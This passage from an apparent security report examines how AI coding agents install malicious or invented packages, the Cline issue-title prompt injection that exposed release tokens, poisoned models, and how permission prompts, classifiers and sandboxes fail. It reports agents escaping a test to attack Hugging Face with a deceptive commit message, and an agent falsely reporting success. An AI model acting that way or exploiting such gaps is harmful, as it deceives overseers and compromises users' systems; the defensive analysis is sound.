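One model made an ordinary mistake, without any poisoning, and people copied it. The resulting commands could have run an attacker's code if the attacker had registered the name before Eriksen did. By comparison, Hu and colleagues planted about half a million documents to teach a model one harmful command. They could choose the command and its trigger, though, while a slopsquatter can only use the mistakes that models happen to make. Two or three downloads a day is also a small number, although a name in a popular project would probably attract many more.

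The agents that tried to install react-codeshift trusted a file that another model had written months earlier, and probably hadn't invented the name themselves. So even a model that never hallucinates could have run the command.

### How often models invent package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 for *We have a package for you!*, the best-known early measurement of invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

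In April 2026, Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked the package names in the answers against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented if no such package existed when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered it later.

| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Invented, all package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
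|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks better in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

The range of 3.6% to 5.0% is about the same as that of the better commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek's open model no longer does much worse than the others, but the best rate has hardly changed in two years. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training.

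All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but account for 42% of the times a model used an invented name. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a fairly short list of names. Registry rules block attackers from some of them, including four JavaScript names that only one organisation can register.

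Few people seem to be exploiting this so far. Over about six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and at least two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk per answer. About 2.7% of answers contained an invented name, and one name in 2,282 is known to have gained a malicious package:

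0.027 × 1/2,282 ≈ 0.000012, or one answer in about 85,000

If all 25 packages had been malicious, the figure would be one in about 3,400. Both numbers are calculated as if every invented name were equally common, but a sensible attacker would register the common ones first. They also hold only if the agent installs every package it names and the registry never removes the malware.

At least 23 of the names that models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. For 13 of them, npm has put its own placeholder under the name, so installing one of those today should be harmless. But anyone who followed the same suggestion while the malware was still available would have installed it.

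Churilov's models only wrote answers and couldn't look anything up. An agent can check the registry before installing, so its rate of invented names may be much lower. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that used the Celery package without naming it in the documentation, and all seven models worked out the right name in every run. But Celery is very well known, so this is weak evidence about obscure packages, where mistakes are more likely.

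### Names that are newer than the model

Models do much worse with names that appeared after their training. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this with GitHub repositories instead of packages. A repository's address contains its owner's name, but people often ask for a project by its title alone, so the model has to supply the owner.

Spira and colleagues asked six models for the command to download each of 15 projects. The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. In 27% of the answers about the newer projects, the models gave an owner's name that nobody had registered. Models often repeated the project's title as the owner's name, which an attacker could guess without testing any model.

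In tests with the command-line version of Cursor, a coding agent, 6.6% of addresses were wrong when the agent searched the web first, compared with 99.1% when it didn't. The agent skipped the search about a third of the time, though the rate varied with the model and the wording of the request.

The researchers then registered an owner name that assistants often invent and briefly put a repository containing hostile instructions under it. In eight tests of 20 attempts each, covering six coding assistants, the assistants carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts. The assistant had to make two mistakes, fetching the wrong project and then obeying its README, because downloading a repository doesn't run its code. Installing the wrong package can be enough by itself, since installation can run the package's code.

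### Unclaimed names in company documentation

Wrong package names also appear in documentation that an agent has good reason to trust. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and the Fortune 500. They were looking for llms.txt and llms-full.txt, files that websites publish to guide AI models through their content.

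They found 8,265 such files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, referred to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server when run.

Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact. A few dozen more followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups. The packages also reported which programs had started the install, and these records showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes (an agent from Nous Research) had been involved.

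The error here was in the documentation. An agent that installed one of these packages was following the instructions of the company whose product it was trying to use. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and hallucinated documentation as possible reasons for the missing names. Only the last begins with a model's mistake, so reducing hallucinations would fix only part of the problem.

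This is much stronger evidence than the react-codeshift downloads, because contact with the server proves that the code ran, and the process records link installs to agents. It doesn't give a success rate, since nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. Some of the machines may have been disposable test environments with nothing worth stealing.

### Setup instructions: the model's part and the harness's part

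Bagmar and Saraf's documentation test in June 2026 shows that agents do install such packages, but it can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They prepared Python projects whose setup files or messages directed the agent to a wrong package, a dangerous version or an untrusted registry, then asked the agent to set up the project. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided it or warned about it before installing anything.

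Agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in almost every run. Names that differed from the real one by something like a missing hyphen were harder to catch, and Cursor, with its automatic choice of model, tried to install them in 28 of 30 runs.

Untrusted sources fooled agents far more often. A project can direct the package manager to an extra registry as well as the usual one. Many companies do this for private packages, so the instruction looks normal, but an attacker can use it to supply a tampered package.

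The table shows how often two Claude models caught some of the attacks in two harnesses, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name with altered punctuation | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
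| Untrusted registry on the internet | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Extra registry hidden in a package list | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Version with a known flaw | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Within Claude Code, detection depended on the model. Opus caught the registry on the same machine every time, Sonnet caught it in 3 of 10 runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 never did. Before refusing, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code that would have sent out the user's secrets. Sonnet could presumably have done the same, but in a failed run it installed the package and reported success.

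The harness also affects detection, and neither Claude Code nor Copilot was always safer. Moving Opus from Claude Code to Copilot cut its detection of the local registry from 10 of 10 to 9 of 30. For Sonnet and the internet registry, the same move raised detection from none to 10 of 10. A company therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one harness will do as well in another.

Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause for approval before a command runs, and Copilot's security-minded standing instructions. The experiment doesn't confirm either explanation, because it swapped whole harnesses, which differ in many ways, and every run was automatic, with nobody to approve commands. The local registry is also a debatable test because, as the researchers acknowledge, developers often run one for legitimate reasons.

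All nine combinations installed versions with known flaws in all 270 runs. Opus often named the flaw afterwards, as it did in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code. Because the flaw is latent, a late warning still gives the developer time to switch to a safe version, but a malicious package's code may have already run before the warning comes. In the tests of wrong names, agents tried to install the attacker's package 91 times and raised the problem afterwards in 68 of those cases.

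Instructions to be careful helped only with the danger they mentioned. With a detailed warning about package sources, OpenAI's models in Codex caught the hidden registry 93% of the time, up from 0%, but they still installed every flawed version. A separate instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's detection of one flawed package from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks names, sources and versions before an install starts. It caught the attack in 10 of 11 test scenarios. In the one it missed, an error message recommended a real but unrelated package, which every agent had refused to install even without the program. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. They designed the program with the test scenarios in mind, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who knew how it worked.

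### PromptMink: packages written to appeal to agents

The criminals behind PromptMink seem to have tried to make models recommend their packages, rather than waiting for a model to make a mistake as slopsquatters do. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign for the security company ReversingLabs, which attributes it to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

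Between September 2025 and April 2026, ReversingLabs found 60 packages in more than 300 versions, mostly on npm. The "bait" packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code themselves. Each one depended on a second package that contained the malware, and the package manager installed both together. The malware collected passwords and wallet keys, and later versions also copied whole projects and gave the attackers remote access to the computer.

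Putting the bait and the malicious code in separate packages made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and pointed the bait package to it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had built up.

The bait packages also came with detailed documentation that praised their effectiveness. Pezo suspects that it was really meant for coding agents searching for a package to fit their task, and points out that attackers can test such text on a model before publishing it. The thieves in the 2024 wallet theft also wrote documentation that closely matched what a user might ask for.

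The evidence that this worked on agents comes from two cases. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that it had used one of the bait packages because the package had a function it needed. On 28 February, a change to a cryptocurrency trading project added the same package, and the project's records list Claude Opus as a co-author. Pezo writes that the trading program ran the malicious code as a result, but doesn't report any stolen money.

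Neither case shows that the documentation caused an agent to choose the package. A co-author label doesn't show whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it. Nobody compared the bait with similar packages that had plainer descriptions, or counted how many agents considered it and chose something else. The campaign is good evidence that criminals are publishing malware that agents may install, but it only weakly supports the claim that they can influence which packages agents choose.

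It isn't evidence of data poisoning either. The packages were only months old, so an agent could easily have found them through a search rather than from a model's training data.

Checking the package's existence and name wouldn't have helped here, because the bait was a real package under its own name. Scanning the bait alone wouldn't have found anything malicious either. The check has to cover every package installed with it and run again whenever one of them changes.

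## Pipeline edits and pushed commits: harm on shared machines

A malicious package harms the machine that installs it, but an agent that can also push commits or edit build instructions can spread the harm to other machines, including those that build the software and those that run it. In February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding tool. The theft probably began with an AI agent that the project used to sort bug reports.

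### From a push to a release

A commit stays on the developer's machine until somebody pushes it to the shared repository. Developers usually push to a branch, a separate line of work, and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the project's main version.

Editing the pipeline or pushing a commit can start a CI job. A shared machine fetches the changed code, installs the packages it needs, builds the program and runs the tests. Much of this work runs code from the commit, so an altered test or build script is enough to run a harmful command there. Editing the CI instructions can do more, because they determine which jobs run, when, and which of the project's stored keys they receive.

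Some jobs hold tokens, which work like passwords for programs. A test job may need only a token that can read the repository, but a release job often holds one that can publish to a registry such as npm. Anyone who steals a publishing token may be able to use it from their own computer, without going through the repository. Users would then get the attacker's release the next time they install or update the program.

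Few of these steps need a person on a typical GitHub project. A developer with write access can push to a branch and start CI jobs without anyone's approval, and so can an agent using the developer's account. Someone normally has to merge the pull request, but review is optional unless the project requires it. Some projects then wait for a maintainer to approve each release, while others publish automatically every night.

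CI usually runs before review, because reviewers want to see whether the tests pass. Rejecting a harmful pull request keeps it out of the main version but doesn't undo what its code has already done on the CI machine. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for CI jobs, describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that searched for badly configured projects in early 2026. One of its pull requests, to a list of Go software called awesome-go, started a CI job and stole the job's token without anyone having to merge the change.

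### How an issue title could lead to Cline's release keys

Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to their repository on 21 December 2025 to respond to new issues (bug reports and requests). The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and ran inside a CI job. Later that month, security researcher Adnan Khan found a serious weakness in this setup. According to his report, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the agent could run shell commands, read and change files, and search the web. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

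The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only other secret the agent could reach directly was the Claude API key. The agent therefore appeared to have no way to publish a release.

But the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could use it to give the agent instructions. Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. The code was in a package's install script, so it ran before the model could inspect it.

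From there, an attacker could reach Cline's publishing tokens through a cache, a set of files that CI jobs reuse to save time. Cline's nightly release job used the same cache as the agent's job, so an attacker could leave altered files there, wait for the nightly job to load them and take its tokens. Those tokens covered npm and two stores for editor extensions. They also worked for ordinary releases, because Cline published its nightly and ordinary versions under the same identities.

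### Fifty days open, then the wrong token deleted

The weakness remained for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan had reported it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately; three later attempts to reach Cline also fail |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache |
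| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working tokens for npm and one of the extension stores |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |

Cline fixed the weakness about 30 minutes after the findings became public, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. The paper's timeline shows an account named "glthub-actions", easily mistaken for GitHub's own automation, opening and closing test issues on 31 January. Those issues and the failed release jobs that followed are consistent with an attack through the agent. Khan considers the agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it.

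The release itself did little damage. According to OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, its only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated open-source package. The Cline program was identical to the previous version. The attacker could have used the same script to install malware.

The release was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it affected anyone who installed that version of Cline's command-line tool, but not users of its editor extensions. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected, since automated scanners also download packages and one person may install the same version several times. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

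Cline's first repair failed because the maintainers deleted the wrong npm token. On 11 February they told Khan they had checked every release since December, found nothing unauthorised and concluded that users didn't need to do anything. That check couldn't reveal a stolen token that nobody had used yet.

On 17 February, Cline published a clean version, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the right token. It also changed its npm publishing so that the CI job proves its identity for each release instead of relying on a stored token, so a thief can't take a token and use it a week later. Someone who can run code inside the release job might still be able to publish. Cline had already made it harder to run code there on 9 February, when it removed the cache from its release jobs.

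### The agent only had to run one command

The Cline case isn't evidence of data poisoning. If the attacker did go through the agent, a hostile issue title misled it while it was working, and its training played no part. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how many models have backdoors or how often a backdoor would activate in a CI job.

The attack Khan describes shows how much damage one bad command can do in a job like Cline's. The agent only has to install a package, and the attacker's code carries out the remaining steps. If one of Hu and colleagues' poisoned models had been running in Cline's job and had encountered its trigger, the script it downloaded could have reached the same cache and, through it, the same tokens.

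Human approval wouldn't necessarily have stopped it. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But the nightly job ran on a schedule and held tokens with the same power. Anyone with the npm token could publish directly, without a maintainer's approval.

Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests its job required. He also recommended keeping caches out of release jobs and publishing nightly versions under separate names with separate credentials. These limits would help against a poisoned model as well as a hostile issue title, whereas a filter for suspicious titles would not stop a backdoor triggered by an ordinary file path.

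The AI agent let anyone who could write an issue title exploit the pipeline's shared cache and overly powerful tokens. Both were weaknesses in their own right, and Khan says that prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft are all well-known techniques. But without the agent, an outsider would have needed to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find another flaw in the pipeline to exploit those weaknesses. A simple program that sorted issues by keyword would not have followed instructions in a title.

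The damage could also extend beyond a single project. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical company whose laptops, CI machines and cloud accounts all use an agent with the same hidden behaviour. If the agents can also change the backups, the company may not be able to recover by restoring an earlier copy.

### The CI job at Hugging Face ran

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also reached a CI pipeline, but apparently didn't affect a release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents running those models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and according to the published accounts, the attack involved neither poisoned training data nor a hidden trigger.

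On 13 July, the agents used a stolen key to change a private Hugging Face repository, open a draft pull request and start a CI job, according to OpenAI's technical report. The job was meant to run a network beacon, a small program that contacts an outside server to show that the code has run. OpenAI doesn't describe any control that blocked the job. The attempt ended when the pull request closed and the branch disappeared, without a merge, release or deployment. OpenAI doesn't say who closed the pull request, so it's unclear whether a defender stopped the agents or they cleaned up after themselves.

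Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of software) and found them clean. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later report, says the agents had gained permission to write to repositories through a compromised GitHub app, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a changed repository, possibly because the review looked at what remained after the branch was gone.

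The agent that opened the pull request also gave it an inaccurate, harmless-sounding commit message. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they had another AI agent read the record of this episode, and its summary did not make clear that the pull request was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

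Both readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. Two summaries of one episode are too few to judge how well AI reviewers perform in general, but they show why a project shouldn't treat another agent's approval as equivalent to a person's, especially when the same model may have written the change.

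### GitHub's rules for its own agent

By default, CI jobs don't start when GitHub's hosted coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, pushes to a pull request. A person has to inspect the changes and approve the run first, and GitHub advises particular care with edits to the CI instructions.

Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* also states that the agent works in a sandbox with restricted internet access and responds only to users who have permission to change the repository. The permission rule would have prevented a stranger from starting Cline's agent just by opening an issue, but a maintainer could still give an agent a task that includes a stranger's text.

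The table compares the hosted agent's default rules with those for an agent running on a developer's computer under the developer's GitHub account.

| Step | Local agent | GitHub's hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | Any branch the developer may change | Only branches whose names begin with "copilot/" |
| Start a CI job | Usually no approval needed | A user with write permission must approve |
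| Approve the pull request | Another person, if the project requires review | The person who requested the pull request can't approve it; the project's existing review rules still apply |

The local agent has more freedom because GitHub treats its pushes as the developer's own, so a company could keep every default for the hosted agent and still let a local one start CI jobs unsupervised. The hosted agent's rules also would not have stopped the attackers at Hugging Face, who used stolen credentials.

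Project administrators can also turn off the approval step for CI. GitHub introduced this setting in March, explaining that waiting for approval slows down testing (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). This is understandable, since an agent can't easily correct its mistakes without test results. But GitHub warns that skipping approval may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or read CI secrets.

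A project could avoid much of this trade-off by running the agent's tests in a job with no secrets, no write access and no cache shared with release jobs. The agent would get quick feedback, and a harmful command could steal much less. The project could then require approval only for jobs that need real credentials. This takes more work to set up, and some tests need an outside service.

### Flaws that nobody accepted

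Commit rights also worsen the older threat of latent flaws, because the developer no longer decides whether to accept each suggestion. An agent running a poisoned model like those in *Poison with Style* can write, commit and push an insecure setting without anyone seeing it.

The project's history may then mislead a team about who checked the code. Microsoft says the hosted agent's commits list the developer who assigned the task as a co-author. This helps the team see who requested a change, but it doesn't show that the developer read it.

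By default, GitHub's agent checks its own code for security problems, runs it through Copilot's code review tool, and tries to fix any problems before finishing the pull request. These checks should catch some ordinary mistakes, such as a password written into the code. A planted flaw may be harder to detect, since Yan and colleagues disguised flaws specifically to get past scanners and language models. Administrators can also switch the checks off to save time.

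It is hard to say how often agents' changes enter projects without human review. GitHub's documentation gives the default rules but not the share of projects that keep them, and the accounts of the Cline and Hugging Face incidents don't measure how often this happens either. Repository records can also mislead, because a person may approve a change after a glance, and a developer working alone may read every line but merge the change without recording a review.

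The earlier made-up example, in which latent flaws caused harm in 15 of 10,000 cases, shows why the rate matters. If an agent commits every flaw it writes, the step in which developers accept only 30% of them disappears:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 50 in 10,000

If nobody reviews the changes either, the number doubles to 100. Review makes only this much difference because the example assumes that it misses half the flaws. Suppose instead that careful reviewers catch 90%. The agent's flaws would then cause harm in 10 cases out of 10,000 if every change went through review. If one change in five skipped it, 28% of the flaws would get through:

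0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

That would mean 28 harmful cases in 10,000, nearly three times as many. So a team with excellent reviewers loses much of their benefit if even a modest share of its agents' changes skips review.

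## Permission prompts, sandboxes and install checks

Code review can't stop a command that has already run on the developer's machine. A harness can act earlier by asking the user for approval, having a second model check the command, or limiting what the command can access. Claude Code and Codex offer all three, but their defaults rely on different ones.

### What each agent may do without asking

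Claude Code used to ask for approval before running most commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those prompts with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's manual page *Permission modes*, current versions normally start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or their company has chosen another setting.

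In auto mode, Claude can edit most files in the project folder without a check, but most shell commands go to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks commands that download and run code, send sensitive data to outside addresses, or permanently destroy files that existed before the session. It allows Claude to install packages the project already lists and to push to any ordinary branch of the project's repository, including the main one. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed direct pushes to the main branch as blocked, so this default has become looser.

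Users can switch back to Manual mode, which restores the prompts. They can also choose "bypass permissions" mode, which skips the prompts and the classifier except in a few cases, such as a command to delete the user's home folder. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments without internet access.

Codex relies first on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but those commands can't access the internet or write outside it. The agent has to ask the user before doing either. OpenAI's *Permission modes* recommends this setting for most tasks. Desktop app users can select two other modes only after enabling them: automatic review, in which another agent answers the requests, and full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

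Hu and colleagues trained a poisoned model that tries to download and run a script. Claude Code would block a command like this only if another model classified it as dangerous. In Codex, the download would fail unless somebody approved it.

### How often people approve

A permission prompt lets the user refuse an action, just as autocomplete let them refuse a suggestion by not pressing Tab. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of prompts, then reported 97% in its August announcement. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

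Anthropic therefore tested whether people refuse harmful commands. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that did better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop from 17% to 5% within a session, and the drop fits what Oh and colleagues saw when hurried developers accepted poisoned autocomplete suggestions.

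Many users had set up their agents to skip the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Another 43% of command-line users had rules that let the agent run any program in Python or a similar language, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. In an earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

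These figures predate the change of default, which may have moved some people from bypass mode to auto mode. That would be an improvement, since auto mode ignores the overly broad rules. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who had read every prompt carefully.

### Using a second model to check the first

Claude Code's classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that tends towards blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read. A misbehaving agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly.

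OpenAI's automatic review is narrower. The reviewing agent considers only requests to leave the sandbox or use certain outside tools, and anything that stays inside the sandbox runs without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this system.

The table shows how often each system let a dangerous action through.

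| System | Measured by | Test material | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic and a research company | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
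| Codex | OpenAI | Synthetic cases of going beyond instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data | 0.7% |

The 17% figure comes from real work, but from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked Claude to tidy up a pull request hadn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

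Both systems rarely block legitimate work. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. In a sample of requests from OpenAI staff, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of those that a person had approved.

In the made-up example from the start, the harness permitted 90% of harmful calls, and the direct action caused harm in 3,240 of 10,000 cases. The results from the study of 1,053 testers can replace that guess:

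People approving prompts: 0.4 × 0.864 × 0.9 = 0.311, or about 3,110 in 10,000

Automatic screening: 0.4 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.040, or about 400 in 10,000

Screening prevents most of the harm, but the 400 cases that remain are still far more than the 15 for the latent flaw. To get down to 15, screening could miss only one case in 240, and only OpenAI's result for prompt injections comes close to that rate.

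None of these tests used a poisoned model, which makes some of the other published results less relevant. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt injections against each of several models, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models themselves were resisting nearly every injection, whereas a poisoned model wouldn't resist its own payload.

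In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. Some of that reduction may have come from the sandbox, which full access removes, rather than the reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

Poison that entered through pretraining data may also affect the reviewer, because the agent and its reviewer often come from the same company and may have been trained on some of the same web pages. A planted claim that a certain command is normal company procedure could then influence both. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a reviewer from another company might reduce the risk.

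### What a sandbox limits

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to anything outside the permitted files and network addresses, whether or not the sandbox can recognise a command as harmful. This is particularly useful against poisoned models, because a defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

Sandboxing also reduces the number of permission prompts people have to answer. *Claude Code sandboxing* reports that Claude Code's optional sandbox cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate a similar effect with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but with automatic review only three did. These numbers are an example from one company's setup and would change with the kind of work and the settings.

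The main drawback of blocking internet access is that ordinary development often needs it, for example to install a package, fetch a colleague's changes or test against an outside service. A team can instead allow particular addresses. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company does this for its own staff, permitting expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. Someone has to maintain that list, and data could leak through any address on it.

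A sandbox also can't protect the project from an agent that has permission to change it. A poisoned model could delete the source code or add a flaw without leaving the project folder. Codex makes the project's version history read-only, so committed work survives a deletion, but this safeguard can't detect flaws in new code.

A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's own file-editing tools or to outside tools connected to it. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer) covers those tools too, but the developer then has to set it up and decide which credentials to put inside.

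### Checks at the package manager

A package manager can block a risky install whether a person or an agent requests it. Four kinds of check are common, and each addresses a different weakness.

The first blocks install scripts. npm version 12 came out on 8 July 2026 (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026). It no longer runs scripts from a project's dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). pnpm, a popular alternative to npm, has blocked them since January 2025. npm's new rule also blocks the builds of packages with parts that must be compiled on the user's machine, so CI jobs that use such packages may fail until someone approves those packages.

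Blocking a package's install script mostly delays malicious code, because the package can still run its code when a program first loads it, which may be only seconds later. If the agent can approve install scripts, even that delay disappears, so a person should decide whether to approve them.

A waiting period before new releases can be installed gives other people time to discover malware. According to Stephane Robert's blog, pnpm has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. That wait would have avoided the unauthorised Cline release, which was available for about eight hours. It would have done little against the PromptMink campaign, whose packages attracted users over several months. The wait can also delay an urgent security fix.

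A company can instead keep a list of approved packages, usually by running its own registry and having everyone install from there. This blocks invented package names, because nobody will have approved them, and it would block the PromptMink bait unless it fooled a reviewer. But reviewers have to check each new package and its dependencies while developers wait. Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to install from a public registry instead of the company's own, but only if someone has told it that the company has one.

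Pinning means recording the exact version of every package, normally in a lock file that the package manager creates. Later installs use the same versions, so a project doesn't automatically pick up a malicious update. Pinning doesn't help if the recorded version is already malicious. It also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the file, which matters because the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests installed versions with known flaws every time.

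npm and pnpm both create lock files by default. Python's pip has traditionally been more permissive. It doesn't pin a project's packages on its own, and it runs a package's build code without asking when no ready-built version is available. An agent may therefore get more protection in a JavaScript project than in a Python one on the same computer.

### Five actions and four controls

A protected branch, usually the project's main version, accepts only changes that meet certain rules, such as approval by a colleague. The table compares it with the other three controls. "Prompt" means that a person or an automatic reviewer has to approve the action.

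| Action | Prompt | Sandbox | Package check | Protected branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch and run a script | Stops it if the reviewer refuses | Stops the download if the network is off | No effect | No effect |
| Install a package | Stops it if the reviewer recognises the danger | Stops the download, or limits what the package can reach | Can stop install scripts, new releases and unapproved packages | Keeps the package out of the main version until review |
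| Change a shell start-up file | Stops it if the reviewer refuses | Stops it, because the file is outside the project | No effect | No effect |
| Edit a CI file | Often doesn't appear, because the file is in the project | Allows it | No effect | Keeps the edit out of the main version until review |
| Push a commit | Stops it if the reviewer refuses | Stops it if the network is off | No effect | Stops direct pushes to the main version |
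| **What the control leaves** | Mistaken approvals | Damage to the project, and leaks to permitted addresses | Malware in older or approved packages | Damage on the developer's machine and in CI jobs on other branches |
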